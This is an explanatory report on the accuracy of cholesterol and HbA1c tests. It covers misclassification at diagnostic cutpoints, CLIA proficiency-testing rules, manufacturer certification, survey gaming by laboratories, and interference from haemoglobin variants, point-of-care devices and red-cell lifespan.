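Hoerger and colleagues estimated how many adults would land in the wrong cholesterol category because of bias in routine methods. They modeled American men's cholesterol as a normal distribution with a mean of 202 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 40.5, which puts 48.0% of men below 200, 34.6% between 200 and 239, and 17.4% at 240 or above. They then shifted the distribution by each method's bias and counted the men who changed category.

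If a method reads 5% high, a man whose true value is between about 190 and 200 gets a result above 200, and a man between about 229 and 240 gets a result above 240. About 9% of men are in the first range and 8% in the second, so the method misclassifies about 17% of men even if it repeats its results perfectly. For small biases, each 1% puts roughly 3.5% of men in the wrong category. The effect is large because the 200 cutpoint is almost at the average, where men are most numerous.

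Adding up the wrong categories in Hoerger and colleagues' results gives these totals:

| Survey year | Bias measured against | Men misclassified | Women misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | all-method average | 13.8% | 13.6% |
| 2000 | CDC method | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 2006 | CDC method | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2009 | all-method average | 5.4% | 5.4% |

The 13.8% for 1985 consists of 8.2% of men whose category was too high and 5.6% whose category was too low. About one in eight men with truly high cholesterol would have received a borderline result. By 2006, about one in 90 would have.

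The surveys behind the 1985 and 2009 figures had no CDC value and used processed samples, which may be why the 2009 figure is higher than the 2006 one. The 1985 sample also had a concentration of about 257 mg/dL, and a method's bias may be different at 200 mg/dL. The fall from 13.8% to 5.4% is therefore only approximate.

Studies of desk-top analysers found similar error rates on real samples. In Kaufman and colleagues' 1990 comparison, the two accurate analysers put 95% and 94% of samples in the right cholesterol category, while the three biased ones put 74% to 83% in the right category.

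### What ±6% means at 6.5%

CAP's limit for HbA1c surveys, 6% either way, allows results from about 6.1% to 6.9% when the true value is 6.5%, the cutpoint for diabetes. A laboratory can therefore pass the survey and still tell a person exactly at the cutpoint that they don't have diabetes. The range of acceptable results is slightly wider than the American Diabetes Association's whole pre-diabetes category, which runs from 5.7% to 6.4% according to *A1c*, a 2010 article in CAP Today.

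Most laboratories do better than the limit, but the bias of some methods still matters. If the percentage biases that the 2026 survey found at HbA1c values near 7% also hold at lower values, a person with a true value of 6.3% would get about 6.5% from Tosoh's G8 and 6.2% from two other methods. A second test on the same type of analyser would probably give the same wrong result.

The cutpoint is also uncertain by a similar amount. The analysis behind 6.5% grouped people in steps of half a percentage point, so it could not distinguish 6.5% from a nearby value such as 6.3%. *Thresholds of various glycemic measures for diagnosing diabetes*, a study of a Japanese community, cites French research that followed people over time and found 6.0% the best threshold for predicting eye damage. More exact laboratory measurements would make diagnoses more consistent, but they would not show which cutpoint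 is best.

### The patient's own variation

A person's cholesterol also changes from day to day, by an average CV of 6.1%. GAO combines this with the laboratory's error:

total error = bias + 1.96 × √(laboratory CV² + biological CV²)

With a bias and a laboratory CV of 3% each, this is 3% + 1.96 × √(3² + 6.1²), or about 16%. For a person whose true value is 240 mg/dL, the formula gives these ranges:

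| Source of error | Likely range of results (mg/dL) |
|---|---|
| Laboratory only | 219–261 |
| Biological variation only | 211–269 |
| Both, one test | 201–279 |
| Both, average of two tests | 210–270 |

One test could put this person almost anywhere in the borderline category or well into the high one. A laboratory with no measurement error would narrow the range to 211–269, and a second blood sample on another day would narrow it by nearly as much. Further samples help less, because averaging more tests does not reduce the 3% bias. Averaging four tests from the same laboratory would still leave a range of about 217 to 263.

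On the men's distribution that Hoerger and colleagues used, biological variation alone would put about one man in six in the wrong category after a single test, even with a perfect laboratory. That is several times the 2.3% misclassified because of laboratory bias in 2006. Once bias was that small, repeating the test helped a patient more than recalibrating the analyser.

Some people's cholesterol can vary much more than the average person's. In one study GAO describes, a man's cholesterol dropped from nearly 300 mg/dL to just over 220 in a week. In another, researchers measured 20 people weekly for four weeks, and 40% of them moved into or out of a risk category. Two of the 20 moved from desirable to high risk.

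For these reasons, the American guidelines told doctors to measure cholesterol on two occasions and average the results, and to add a third test if the first two differed by 30 mg/dL or more. GAO reported that some researchers doubted whether doctors did this. GAO itself advised thinking of cholesterol as a range rather than a fixed number, and by that standard a single value near a cutpoint has never been good enough for a diagnosis.

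HbA1c varies much less within a person. The 2009 committee put its day-to-day variation at about 2%, compared with 12% to 15% for fasting glucose. At 12%, a person who averages 126 mg/dL could have a fasting result from about 96 to 156. For a true HbA1c of 6.5%, combining the 2% with the between-laboratory CV of 2.7% from the 2026 surveys gives a range of about 6.1% to 6.9%. Laboratories contribute more of this uncertainty than the patient does, while for cholesterol the patient contributes more. The committee still recommended a second HbA1c test to confirm the diagnosis.

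### Was better agreement worth the money?

Hoerger and colleagues put the yearly benefit of CDC's cholesterol programmes at between $338 million and $7.6 billion, for a cost of about $1.7 million. The calculation has three factors:

benefit = life-years saved × share due to the programmes × value of a life-year

For the first factor, they used a published estimate that lower cholesterol and statin drugs saved about 1.35 million years of life in the United States in 2000. They calculated the low figure by assuming that the programmes were responsible for 0.5% of this gain and that a year of life is worth $50,000. For the high figure, they used 5% and $113,000.

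The share is the weakest part. Hoerger and colleagues asked four experts to estimate it, and their answers ranged from 2–3% to more than 50%, with a median of 5%. The experts knew the programmes and said the share was hard to estimate. Some of the people who supplied estimates also sat on the committee that had asked for the study. The 0.5% is Hoerger and colleagues' own cautious assumption, lower than any of the experts' answers.

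However, the conclusion that the programmes paid for themselves doesn't depend on the exact share. At $50,000 per year of life, $1.7 million is worth 34 years of life, so the programmes would need credit for only about 0.0025% of the total. They plausibly contributed at least that much, since the trials and population studies behind the guidelines relied on laboratories that CDC had standardized.

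The estimate is a poor guide to what would happen if funding stopped, because the benefits come from improvements between 1980 and 2000 that would not all disappear. Hoerger and colleagues suggest a case in which 1% of the benefits are credited to the programmes and a tenth of that would be lost without them. If a year of life is valued at $50,000, the yearly loss would be about $68 million, still about 40 times the cost. They left out what laboratories and manufacturers spend on taking part, and changes in the cost of medical care.

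They also cite a narrower study, which is easier to test because it traces a bias to its consequences. Gallaher and colleagues estimated in 2004 that systematic errors in calcium tests could add $60 million to $199 million a year to the cost of follow-up tests and procedures. Nobody appears to have made a similar estimate for cholesterol, although the misclassification figures would be a starting point.

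### How guidelines use the numbers now

Doctors still use the 200 mg/dL cutpoint, but they rely on it less. *ADLM guidance document on the measurement and reporting of lipids and lipoproteins* (Cao, Donato and colleagues, 2024) advises American laboratories to print one desirable value, below 200 mg/dL for adults, instead of a table of risk categories. About half of adults exceed it, so a result above 200 is not a diagnosis. The recommended limits are still 3% for bias and 3% for CV, and Cao and colleagues consider total cholesterol results from different laboratories close enough to compare.

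Total cholesterol now also goes into an equation that estimates a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. A result that is 3% too high then raises the estimated risk a little instead of moving the person into a new category. But if the doctor compares the risk with a fixed threshold for treatment, that small error can still change the decision.

Doctors can diagnose diabetes from an HbA1c of 6.5% or from any of three glucose tests, and these often identify different people. *The Role of Hemoglobin A1C in Diabetes Screening and Diabetic Retinopathy* compared HbA1c with fasting and two-hour glucose tests in 10,416 American adults without diagnosed diabetes, using surveys from 2005 to 2016. HbA1c found only 25.9% of those who met the fasting or two-hour glucose criteria, though it wrongly flagged only 0.3% of those who did not. An estimated 60 of every 1,000 adults met the glucose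 criteria, and HbA1c identified about 16 of them. Perfect agreement between laboratories would not remove this difference, because the tests measure different things about a person's glucose.

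## What made laboratories and manufacturers change their methods?

Expert panels could recommend that laboratories keep their bias within 3%, but they could not enforce this limit on laboratories or manufacturers. In the United States, Congress made surveys compulsory for many laboratories, while CDC and NGSP offered manufacturers voluntary certificates.

### The 1988 law

The 1967 law covered laboratories that did business across state lines, so it left out most laboratories in doctors' offices. In 1987 newspapers reported that laboratories were missing cancers on Pap smears, the screening test for cervical cancer. The next year Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), which extended federal rules to almost every medical laboratory.

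Regulators sorted tests into three groups by difficulty. Laboratories that do only simple tests, such as dipping a paper strip in urine, get a waiver and do not have to take part in surveys. Cholesterol was in the middle group when GAO reported in 1994, so laboratories that measured it had to follow rules on staff, quality control and surveys. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has since moved some small cholesterol and HbA1c analysers into the waived group.

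The rules took four years to write. Laboratories already under federal rules had to join surveys from September 1992, and the rest from January 1994, according to FindLaw. By October 1993, 154,403 laboratories had registered with the Health Care Financing Administration, now the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Officials thought another 50,000 should have registered but had not.

About 67,000 of the registered laboratories did only simple tests, and state agencies or private bodies oversaw another 30,500. The government planned to inspect about 41,000 itself, with 180 inspectors. They began in September 1992 and had made 6,200 visits by August 1993, finding major deficiencies at 500 laboratories, or about 8%. At that pace they would have needed more than six years to reach all 41,000, although the agency hoped to finish by March 1995. The early visits were mainly meant to teach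 staff the rules.

### How a compulsory survey works

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Routine chemistry* (2016) requires survey organisers to send at least five samples per round and hold at least three rounds a year. A laboratory's score for a test is the percentage of its results that fall within the legal limit:

score = acceptable results ÷ samples × 100

The pass mark for most tests is 80%, or four out of five. If the organiser can't establish a correct answer for a sample, every laboratory gets credit for it. A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, meets the legal definition of unsuccessful performance.

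After any failed round, the laboratory must correct the problem and keep a record for two years, according to the government's online regulations (eCFR). After a first unsuccessful performance, CMS can order training or technical help instead of imposing penalties. FindLaw's *Condition* lists three exceptions: immediate danger to patients, no satisfactory evidence that the laboratory has fixed the problem, and a poor record of following the rules. Penalties can go as far as loss of the licence.

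The legal limit for error in a total cholesterol result is 10%, so a laboratory can be well outside CDC's 3% limit for bias and still pass. Suppose its results are 5% high on average, with a CV of 3%. If the errors are independent, about 5% of its results would be more than 10% too high, and it would fail about one round in 50. With a bias of 7%, it would fail nearly one round in five.

Even these figures assume that the organiser grades results against the true value. CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing Regulations* (2022) says that organisers generally use peer-group averages, which the rules still allow, so laboratories are not marked down for a bias that all users of their method share.

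### The new limits and the argument over them

In 2022 CMS issued a rule that replaced many of the limits set in 1992 and added 29 tests, including HbA1c. CMS's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988 (CLIA) Proficiency Testing* (2024) lists the new limits, which laboratories have had to meet since January 2025.

| Test | Old limit | New limit | Example target | Acceptable before | Acceptable now |
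|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cholesterol | ±10% | ±10% | 200 mg/dL | 180–220 | 180–220 |
| HDL cholesterol | ±30% | ±20% or ±6 mg/dL, whichever is greater | 35 mg/dL | 24.5–45.5 | 28–42 |
| LDL cholesterol, measured directly | none | ±20% | 100 mg/dL | any | 80–120 |
| Triglycerides | ±25% | ±15% | 150 mg/dL | 112.5–187.5 | 127.5–172.5 |
| HbA1c | none | ±8% | 7.0% | any | 6.44–7.56% |

The LDL limit does not apply to laboratories that calculate LDL with the Friedewald formula. Errors within the other three limits can still add up to a large error in the calculated value. For a patient with total cholesterol of 200, HDL of 50 and triglycerides of 150, the true LDL is 120. If a laboratory reads total cholesterol 10% high, HDL 20% low and triglycerides 15% low, it will report 154.5, which is 29% too high. Each of these errors is within its limit, though all three would rarely be that large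 at once.

To set the limits, CMS asked survey organisers to regrade two years of real results under several possible limits, and looked for ones that 1% to 2% of laboratories would fail to meet on a given sample. It also considered how much each substance varies in people. For 19 of the 53 tests with such data, current methods were not accurate enough to meet a limit based on that variation, so CMS set a looser one. The limits therefore depend heavily on what laboratories can already do, and they mainly catch the worst performers.

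Some commenters on the proposal wanted the LDL limit to be 12%, the target of the National Cholesterol Education Program. CMS ran the simulations again and kept 20%. It argued that a survey limit exists to find laboratories with unacceptable results and should not be used as a goal for accuracy.

The dispute over HbA1c was sharper. In 2019 CMS had proposed a limit of ±10%, when laboratories in CAP's survey were already working to ±6%. The American Diabetes Association and other medical groups objected, and many commenters feared that manufacturers would let their tests become less accurate. One survey organiser supported ±10% because some methods may misread processed samples.

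CMS asked organisers to test limits of 5%, 6%, 8% and 10%, and chose 8%. One limit had to cover every survey, whether it used fresh blood or processed samples, and laboratories that received processed samples had done worse in earlier simulations. CMS could not tell whether the samples or the laboratories' methods caused the worse results. It worried that too tight a limit would fail accurate laboratories and make testing harder to get.

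The difference between a 6% and an 8% limit matters most for methods with a moderate bias. If a method reads 3% high with a CV of 2%, about 7% of its results would fall outside a 6% limit, but fewer than 1% outside an 8% limit.

CAP responded by grading each result twice. It sends the grade at ±8% to the government and the grade at ±6% only to the laboratory, according to Genzen and Sacks (2024), who both sit on CAP's chemistry committee. CAP still requires the laboratories it accredits to review the stricter grade, and NGSP's *New CMS Rule* adds that they must document what they did about any result outside ±6%.

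CMS seems to believe that legal limits can influence manufacturers. When it tightened the limit for lead in blood, it expected manufacturers of poorly performing instruments to improve them before the rule took effect. Yet it did not believe that a loose HbA1c limit would make manufacturers careless. Both beliefs could be true, because a manufacturer that already meets a stricter standard for its customers has little to gain from lowering that standard.

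### Why certification began with manufacturers

In 1994, 45 manufacturers sold 166 systems for measuring total cholesterol, according to GAO. There were more than 154,000 registered laboratories, or about 930 for every system, although not all of them measured cholesterol.

The reference network could not have certified 50,000 laboratories individually. Its chemists ran the Abell-Kendall method by hand, and in 2004 CDC told laboratories to expect results in three to four weeks. A laboratory's certificate cost $375 and required at least six samples every six months, so the network would have had to measure at least 600,000 samples a year. Certifying all 166 systems, at 40 samples each every two years, would have needed about 3,300 samples a year.

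Manufacturers could also fix the cause of a bias by correcting the calibrator for every customer at once, whereas a hospital could only discover that its results were off.

### Why manufacturers sought a voluntary certificate

A company needs FDA clearance to sell a new cholesterol analyser in the United States. FDA checks that the device is accurate and "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. GAO reports that FDA asked companies to compare their analysers with the reference network, but did not require their results to be traceable to it because some analysers already on the market lacked that traceability. Comparison with an older device is a weak check on bias, since the older device may have the same bias.

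FDA's request later became firmer. *Cardiovascular Disease*, a CDC web page archived in 2004, reports that FDA "now requests" that manufacturers have all their devices for total, HDL and LDL cholesterol certified through the network. This was still only a request, but companies had good reason to comply because they needed FDA's approval to sell.

Professional bodies added to the pressure on manufacturers by advising the laboratories that bought their instruments. The National Cholesterol Education Program's laboratory panel recommended that laboratories make their results traceable to the reference system, and the American Diabetes Association recommends HbA1c tests that NGSP has certified. Lists of certified cholesterol systems appeared in a trade newspaper and later online, so laboratory managers could check them before buying.

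CAP's HbA1c survey gives manufacturers another reason to keep their calibration accurate. Each report graphs how far every method is from the reference value, so laboratories can see which company's instruments read high. Laboratories have a reason to avoid biased instruments because they have to explain every result that is more than 6% from the reference value. Genzen and Sacks write that manufacturers have used the survey results to improve their tests.

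### What a certificate does not guarantee

In its 2004 protocol, CDC warns laboratories that a manufacturer's certificate does not guarantee accurate results for every user. It therefore advises them to compare results on some of their own patient samples with a network laboratory's, even if they buy everything from one certified company.

The risk is greater when a laboratory combines an instrument, reagents and calibrators from different companies. In the CAP and CDC study that GAO describes, 14 laboratories using the Olympus Demand analyser with Olympus's own reagents got results that were on average 0.1% low, while seven using it with Technicon's reagents got results that were 5.3% high. According to CDC, laboratories that mix components are primarily responsible for their own accuracy.

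A certificate also names the type of blood sample used in the comparison. A certificate for serum from a vein does not cover blood from a finger prick.

A hospital laboratory administrator described modern instruments to GAO as "black boxes" that were easier to use than older machines but harder to check for internal problems.

### How laboratories can game a survey

Laboratories can recognise survey samples, so they can easily look better by measuring each one several times and reporting the average. Suppose a laboratory's cholesterol results have no bias but a CV of 5%. About 4.6% of single results will fall outside the 10% limit. If the laboratory measures each survey sample four times and reports the average, the CV drops to 2.5% and almost none will. Patients would still get the less precise results, because the laboratory measures their samples once.

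Averaging does not remove bias, so this kind of gaming distorts pass rates and CVs more than it distorts a method's average bias. The fall in cholesterol bias measured against CDC's method is therefore better evidence of improvement than the fall in CVs.

Sending the sample to a better laboratory can hide both faults. The rules forbid this and also forbid laboratories from discussing survey results with one another. Staff and the laboratory director have to sign a statement that they handled the survey samples as they would patients' samples. Under the 1988 law, a laboratory that deliberately referred a survey sample to another laboratory would lose its licence for at least a year. Laboratories that send unclear patient samples elsewhere for confirmation may break the rule by accident if they do the same with a survey sample.

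In 2012 The Dark Report, a trade publication, reported that Ohio State University's medical centre was about to lose its licence and its Medicare payments for laboratory work. The centre had itself reported that it inadvertently referred survey samples. That December, Congress passed a law that let regulators choose lighter penalties. The 2022 rule made clear that the ban on referral also covers waived tests in laboratories that do more difficult work.

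CMS found that some laboratories decided whether to take part in a round of microbiology testing based on what the organiser would ask them to report. It prefers fixed percentage limits partly because they discourage laboratories from looking for the most lenient organiser.

The best way to measure special handling is to send the same material twice, once as a survey sample and once disguised as a patient's. In the 1980s CDC tried this with laboratories that screened urine for drugs, and the laboratories made more mistakes on the disguised samples. This is hard to organise for blood tests, because someone has to submit the samples under invented patients' names. The 2022 rule also removed the government's option to have laboratories analyse survey samples during an on-site visit.

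### Which did more?

For HbA1c, certification seems to have done more than federal regulation to change methods. HbA1c was not a regulated test until 2025, so laboratories only had to check its accuracy twice a year by a method of their choice. Yet the CV across laboratories in CAP's survey had already fallen by more than a quarter since 2010. CMS acknowledges that this happened without a federal requirement for HbA1c surveys.

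The evidence for cholesterol supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Most of the fall in scatter between laboratories came before 1983, when neither the 1988 law nor the certificates existed. Average bias fell later, while the legal limit stayed at 10%. The Kodak analysers that read 4.9% low could have passed most rounds even if organisers had graded them against the true value, so the legal limit gave Kodak little reason to correct them. A certificate, however, required a bias within 3%.

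The law probably did more for laboratories in doctors' offices, many of which had never taken part in a survey. CMS cites Howerton and colleagues, who found that survey performance improved after the 1988 law for almost every test they examined, and improved most in laboratories that had not been required to take part before. Those laboratories now fail surveys about as often as hospital and independent laboratories do.

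CMS also credits better instruments and more practice with survey samples for the improvement, and there was no comparison group of similar laboratories outside the law. Because organisers graded most results against those of peers, the improvement does not show how close small laboratories came to the true value.

Regulators also depended on earlier standardization work. When CMS chose new tests for compulsory surveys, it rejected vitamin D because the methods did not agree well enough for a fair survey.

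The effects of the law and the certificates can't be fully separated. The cholesterol network opened in 1989, after the 1988 law passed but before it was enforced, while laboratories were buying better analysers. Some of the pressure behind the certificates also came from the law. Companies took FDA's requests seriously because they needed its approval, and CAP could enforce its stricter HbA1c limit because many laboratories use its accreditation to meet federal requirements.

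The 2025 change offers a better test. Researchers could follow laboratories that had to join an HbA1c survey for the first time and compare them with laboratories that CAP was already grading at 6%. They would have to allow for improvement already under way, since HbA1c results in CMS's simulations improved between the 2019 proposal and the 2022 rule, before the new limit took effect.

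## Where do HbA1c results still go wrong?

Certificates and surveys have brought more than 96% of the laboratories in CAP's main survey within 6% of the target. That figure covers only ordinary blood, tested in laboratories that choose or have to take part. Results can still mislead a doctor when the patient has an unusual form of haemoglobin, when a clinic uses a small desktop analyser, or when the patient's red cells don't live for the usual four months.

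### Unusual forms of haemoglobin

Most adult haemoglobin is haemoglobin A (HbA). *Hemoglobin Himeji*, a case report on one rare variant, reports more than 1,200 known variants, most of them caused by a small change in one of the protein chains. About 80% cause no symptoms, according to *Hemoglobin Himeji and inconsistent hemoglobin A1c values*. The common ones are S (the sickle cell variant), C, D and E. Someone who inherits one of these from only one parent has the trait, and their red cells contain both HbA and the variant. Traits are common in some places. Only 65.7% of 845 patients with diabetes at a Thai hospital had normal haemoglobin, Mitchai, Suwansaksri and colleagues (2021) found in *Misleading HbA1c Measurement in Diabetic Patients with Hemoglobin Variants*.

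Variants cause the most trouble for methods that separate haemoglobin by charge, such as ion-exchange chromatography and capillary electrophoresis. A variant with a different charge appears in a different place from HbA, and the analyser's software has to recognise it. Suppose 60% of a patient's haemoglobin is HbA, 40% is HbS, and 7% of the HbA is HbA1c. The software gives a result of 7.0% if it divides HbA1c by HbA alone, but 4.2% (60% × 7%) if it divides by all the haemoglobin.

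In an immunoassay, antibodies bind to the end of the beta chain where the glucose sits. The amino acid change in HbS and HbC is only six positions from that end, so it can affect some antibodies, while the changes in HbD and HbE are much further along. Enzymatic methods release the glycated end of the chain and measure it, and boronate affinity methods use a chemical that binds the attached glucose, so both depend less on the rest of the molecule.

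Fetal haemoglobin (HbF), the main form before birth, lacks the beta chains that HbA1c antibodies bind to. The antibodies therefore do not detect HbF, but the analyser still counts it in the total haemoglobin. If 10% of a patient's haemoglobin is HbF, a true HbA1c of 7.0% is reported as about 6.3%. Most adults have very little HbF, but some people have more of it throughout their lives.

NGSP's *HbA1c Assay Interferences* (2024) lists the methods that laboratories use most. It counts interference as significant if the interference shifts a result of 6% or 9% by more than 6% of its value, so a true 9.0% would have to be reported as below 8.46% or above 9.54%. All but two of the listed methods have no significant interference from any of the four traits. The examples below come from that list and from a longer one, NGSP's *Factors that Interfere with HbA1c Test Results* (2024).

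| Type of method | Example | S, C, D and E traits | Raised HbF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ion exchange | Tosoh G8, variant mode | no interference | none up to 30% HbF |
| Ion exchange | Tosoh G8, standard mode | all four interfere | interferes above 7.6% |
| Capillary electrophoresis | Sebia Capillarys 3 | no interference | none below about 16% |
| Immunoassay | Roche Cobas c501 | no interference | interferes above 9.1% |
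| Immunoassay, desktop | Siemens DCA Vantage | studies conflict on S and E | none below 10% |
| Boronate affinity | Trinity | no interference | none below about 10.7% |
| Enzymatic | Mindray BS-600M | no interference | interferes above 9.6% |

The same Tosoh analyser can give a right or wrong result depending on its mode, and NGSP cites a 2018 paper in which software updates both caused and removed interference on Tosoh's machines. On ion-exchange analysers, the batch of reagent may matter too. *Glycemic assessment when hemoglobin A1c is unreliable*, a 2026 review, therefore advises laboratories to check the particular method they use instead of ranking whole types of method.

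Measured errors are often small for current methods. *Analytical performance evaluation of the Mindray enzymatic assay for hemoglobin A1c measurement* reports errors of 2.1% or less for all four variants. *Evaluation of Interference from Hemoglobin C, D, E and S traits* (Rohlfing, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) compared nine immunoassays, four ion-exchange methods and two enzymatic methods with a boronate affinity method. NGSP's longer list cites that study for interference on only two desktop analysers, the DCA Vantage and Roche's b 101.

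*Impact of haemoglobin variants on the diagnostic sensitivity of glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c)* studied people with type 2 diabetes in sub-Saharan Africa, some of whom had sickle cell trait. It compared four types of HbA1c method and checked them against readings from continuous glucose monitors. The methods differed by less than 2 mmol/mol on average, or about 0.2 percentage points, and the trait had no visible effect on how well they tracked glucose. But in *Major Discordance in Hemoglobin A1c Measurement in Sickle Cell Trait*, a 2026 case report, methods disagreed sharply on one person whose haemoglobin was 38.2% HbS. That person also had signs of red-cell destruction, which is unusual with the trait.

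People who inherit haemoglobin variants from both parents, as in sickle cell disease, usually have no HbA and so no HbA1c to measure. *Glycated Haemoglobin Versus Serum Fructosamine in Assessing Glycaemic Control*, a systematic review, describes reports of such patients receiving falsely low values or no value, especially from ion-exchange methods.

A method can also be unaffected by a variant but fail to alert the doctor to its presence. A charge-based analyser shows an extra peak, but immunoassay is the predominant method, and a pathologist quoted by Albert in CAP Today said that immunoassay detects variants poorly "if at all". This matters when the variant also shortens the life of the red cells, because the doctor has no reason to question the result.

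### Small analysers in clinics

A point-of-care analyser gives an HbA1c result from a finger-prick in about ten minutes, while the patient is still in the clinic. In the Netherlands, Lenters-Westra and Slingerland (2010), in *Six of Eight Hemoglobin A1c Point-of-Care Instruments Do Not Meet the General*, tested eight of these analysers against three reference methods, using two reagent batches for each. Two manufacturers withdrew, and only the Afinion and the DCA Vantage met the criteria. Results also differed between batches, so the quality of a clinic's results could change from one month to the next.

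Lenters-Westra and various colleagues have repeated the exercise several times:

| Year | Devices tested | Met the criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 8 | 2 |
| 2014 | 7 | 4 |
| 2018 | 4 | 2 |
| 2021 | 6 | 2, with 2 more borderline |
| 2025 | 19 | 5 |

The criteria and the devices both changed, so the table can't show whether devices are improving. Manufacturers could also decline to take part. CLP Magazine's *International Study Evaluates POC HbA1c Analyzer* reports that the study included only four of about 30 devices on the market in 2018. If makers of weaker devices were more likely to decline, the early pass rates overstate how well devices on the market performed.

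The 2025 evaluation, by Lenters-Westra, Singh and colleagues, is much the broadest. FIND, a non-profit organisation that works on diagnostic tests, paid for it. *Summary & Interpretation*, a digest that promotes one of the successful devices, sets out the results. The investigators applied NGSP's current certification rule with four different comparison methods. They also calculated a score that the IFCC uses:

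sigma = (6.9% − bias) ÷ CV

A device that reads 2% high with a coefficient of variation of 2% scores about 2.5. Routine use requires a score above 2, and clinical trials require a score above 4. Nine devices did not meet the routine standard, and only Abbott's Afinion 2 met the standard for clinical trials.

Under NGSP's rule, EKF's Quo-Lab passed against all four comparison methods. The Afinion 2 was tested twice, passing against all four the first time and three the second. Roche's b 101 and Acon's On Call MultiPro passed against two, and Siemens's Atellica DCA against one. The other 14 devices failed against all four. A manufacturer seeking a certificate needs only one such comparison, so the outcome can depend on which reference laboratory it uses. One of the four comparison methods, the Premier laboratory system, also developed a positive bias in Britain that caused overdiagnosis of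 diabetes and expensive corrections, according to NGSP's 2025 minutes.

Seven of the devices showed no interference from the hemoglobin variants S, C, D or E, and seven showed some. The investigators could not judge the rest, including the Afinion 2, which does not work properly with the frozen samples they used.

Most laboratories with such problems would learn of them from a survey, but many clinics don't take part in one. According to Johns Hopkins Guides' *Point-of-care HbA1c machines*, most point-of-care HbA1c tests are waived under the 1988 law, so their users need no specific training and face no routine inspections or compulsory surveys. In 2025 CAP started a separate survey for waived HbA1c tests, with three samples a round instead of five. It has about 400 participants, while the main survey has more than 2,500. Clinics that pay for a voluntary survey are probably more careful than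 those that don't, so good results would be weak evidence that the others are accurate.

Experts disagree about using point-of-care HbA1c devices to diagnose diabetes. In *Point-of-Care HbA1c in Clinical Practice*, Sacks, Kirkman and Little (2024) accept them for managing known diabetes but want doctors to understand their limits. *Point-of-care HbA1c testing in a tertiary, university referral center* (van Baal, Srasra and colleagues, 2026), which compared the Afinion 2 with a German hospital's laboratory, calls the diagnostic potential of such tests "controversial". By contrast, *Using point-of-care HbA1c to facilitate the identification of diabetes*, a Chinese study of a Sinocare device, supports finger-prick testing to find diabetes in remote clinics with few resources.

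The size of the error matters more for diagnosis than for following a patient over time. *Evaluation of a point-of-care testing platform against a laboratory HbA1c measurement method* found that a device called Finecare, tested in a South African clinic, read on average 1.3% high with finger-prick blood and 4.5% high with whole blood. An error of 4.5% turns a true 6.2% into 6.5%, the threshold for diagnosing diabetes. The Chinese researchers' argument is strongest where patients would otherwise go untested. The 2025 failures are a good reason to confirm a finger-prick diagnosis at a hospital laboratory when one is within reach.

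### Accurate results that misstate glucose

HbA1c depends on both the level of glucose in the blood and how long red cells have been exposed to it. If red cells live for 120 days, the average cell in the blood is about 60 days old. If they live for only 100 days, the average age is 50 days, and a person who would have had an HbA1c of 7.0% has about 5.8%, assuming glucose attaches at a steady rate. The laboratory's result is accurate, but a doctor relying on it will underestimate the patient's glucose.

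NGSP warns that any condition that shortens red-cell life or lowers the cells' average age will falsely lower HbA1c results with every method. Examples are recovery from heavy bleeding and haemolytic anaemia, in which the body destroys red cells too early. A transfusion mixes donor red cells with the patient's own. If a quarter of the red cells come from donors with an HbA1c of 5.4%, a patient at 9.0% will measure about 8.1%.

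Iron-deficiency anaemia, by contrast, is associated with a higher HbA1c, and treatment with iron lowers the result in people with and without diabetes. Iron deficiency is also why HbA1c rises in late pregnancy in women without diabetes. HbA1c is harder to interpret in kidney disease because several things affect it at once, including anaemia and the drug erythropoietin, which makes the body produce new red cells. NGSP cites reports that HbA1c makes glucose control look better than it is in patients on dialysis, and that glycated albumin, a blood protein with glucose attached, is more reliable for them. NGSP still describes the value of HbA1c in kidney disease as controversial.

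HbA1c and continuous glucose monitors can disagree even in healthy people. Supporters of the monitors argue that they are the better guide when the two disagree. Robert Cohen, of the University of Cincinnati, gave healthy volunteers an amino acid containing a heavier form of nitrogen, which marks new red cells, and measured how long the cells survived. According to NGSP's minutes, the gap between the measured HbA1c and the value estimated from the monitor shrank once he corrected for cell lifespan. The minutes give no figures, so it isn't clear how much of the gap the correction explains.

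### A genetic variant that can hide diabetes

HbA1c results can mislead when people unknowingly inherit shorter-lived red cells. Wheeler, Leong and colleagues (2017), in *Impact of common genetic determinants of Hemoglobin A1c on type 2 diabetes*, found 60 genetic variants linked to HbA1c in a study of up to 159,940 people without diabetes. They classed 19 as acting through glucose and 22 as acting through red cells, and could not classify the rest. The glucose variants predicted who later developed type 2 diabetes, but the red-cell variants did not, so the red-cell variants change the test result without changing the risk.

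Most red-cell variants had small effects, but one in the gene for G6PD, an enzyme that protects red cells, had a large effect. About 11% of the copies of this gene in African Americans carry the variant. The gene is on the X chromosome, so men have a single copy. Men with the variant had an HbA1c 0.81 percentage points lower than men without it, and women with two copies of the variant were 0.68 points lower. *HbA1c for type 2 diabetes diagnosis in Africans and African Americans*, a commentary on the study, gives a reduction of 0.26 points for women with one copy.

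The effect in men is about twice the error that CAP's 6% limit allows at the 6.5% cutpoint. A man whose result would otherwise be 6.5% gets about 5.7%, which is at the bottom of the pre-diabetes range.

Wheeler and colleagues checked the explanation with fructosamine, a measure of glucose attached to serum proteins, which does not depend on red cells. HbA1c was 0.31 points lower than predicted from fructosamine for each copy of the variant, and almost exactly as predicted in men without it. This supports the idea that the variant lowers HbA1c without lowering glucose, but it is weaker support for the full 0.81 points.

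Wheeler and colleagues then used survey data on 1,133 African American adults to estimate how many people the test misses. They lowered the cutpoint to 5.7% for men with the variant, 5.8% for women with two copies and 6.2% for women with one. They estimated that HbA1c testing would miss diabetes in about 2.2% of African American adults, or 650,000 people. The survey had no genetic data, so they assumed that the variant was as common in each group as in the population. They also assumed that an adjusted HbA1c gives a correct diagnosis, which nobody confirmed with glucose tests.

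The other red-cell variants explain little of the disagreement between tests. Among 767 people whose fasting glucose indicated undiagnosed diabetes, 390 had an HbA1c below 6.5%. Correcting for red-cell variants moved only five of those 390 above 6.5%.

### Should cutpoints and targets differ between ancestry groups?

African Americans have a higher average HbA1c than Americans of European ancestry, even though some carry a G6PD variant that lowers it. Wheeler and colleagues attribute the difference largely to demographic and metabolic factors. If they are right, most of the difference reflects higher glucose, and a higher treatment target for African Americans would leave some of them undertreated.

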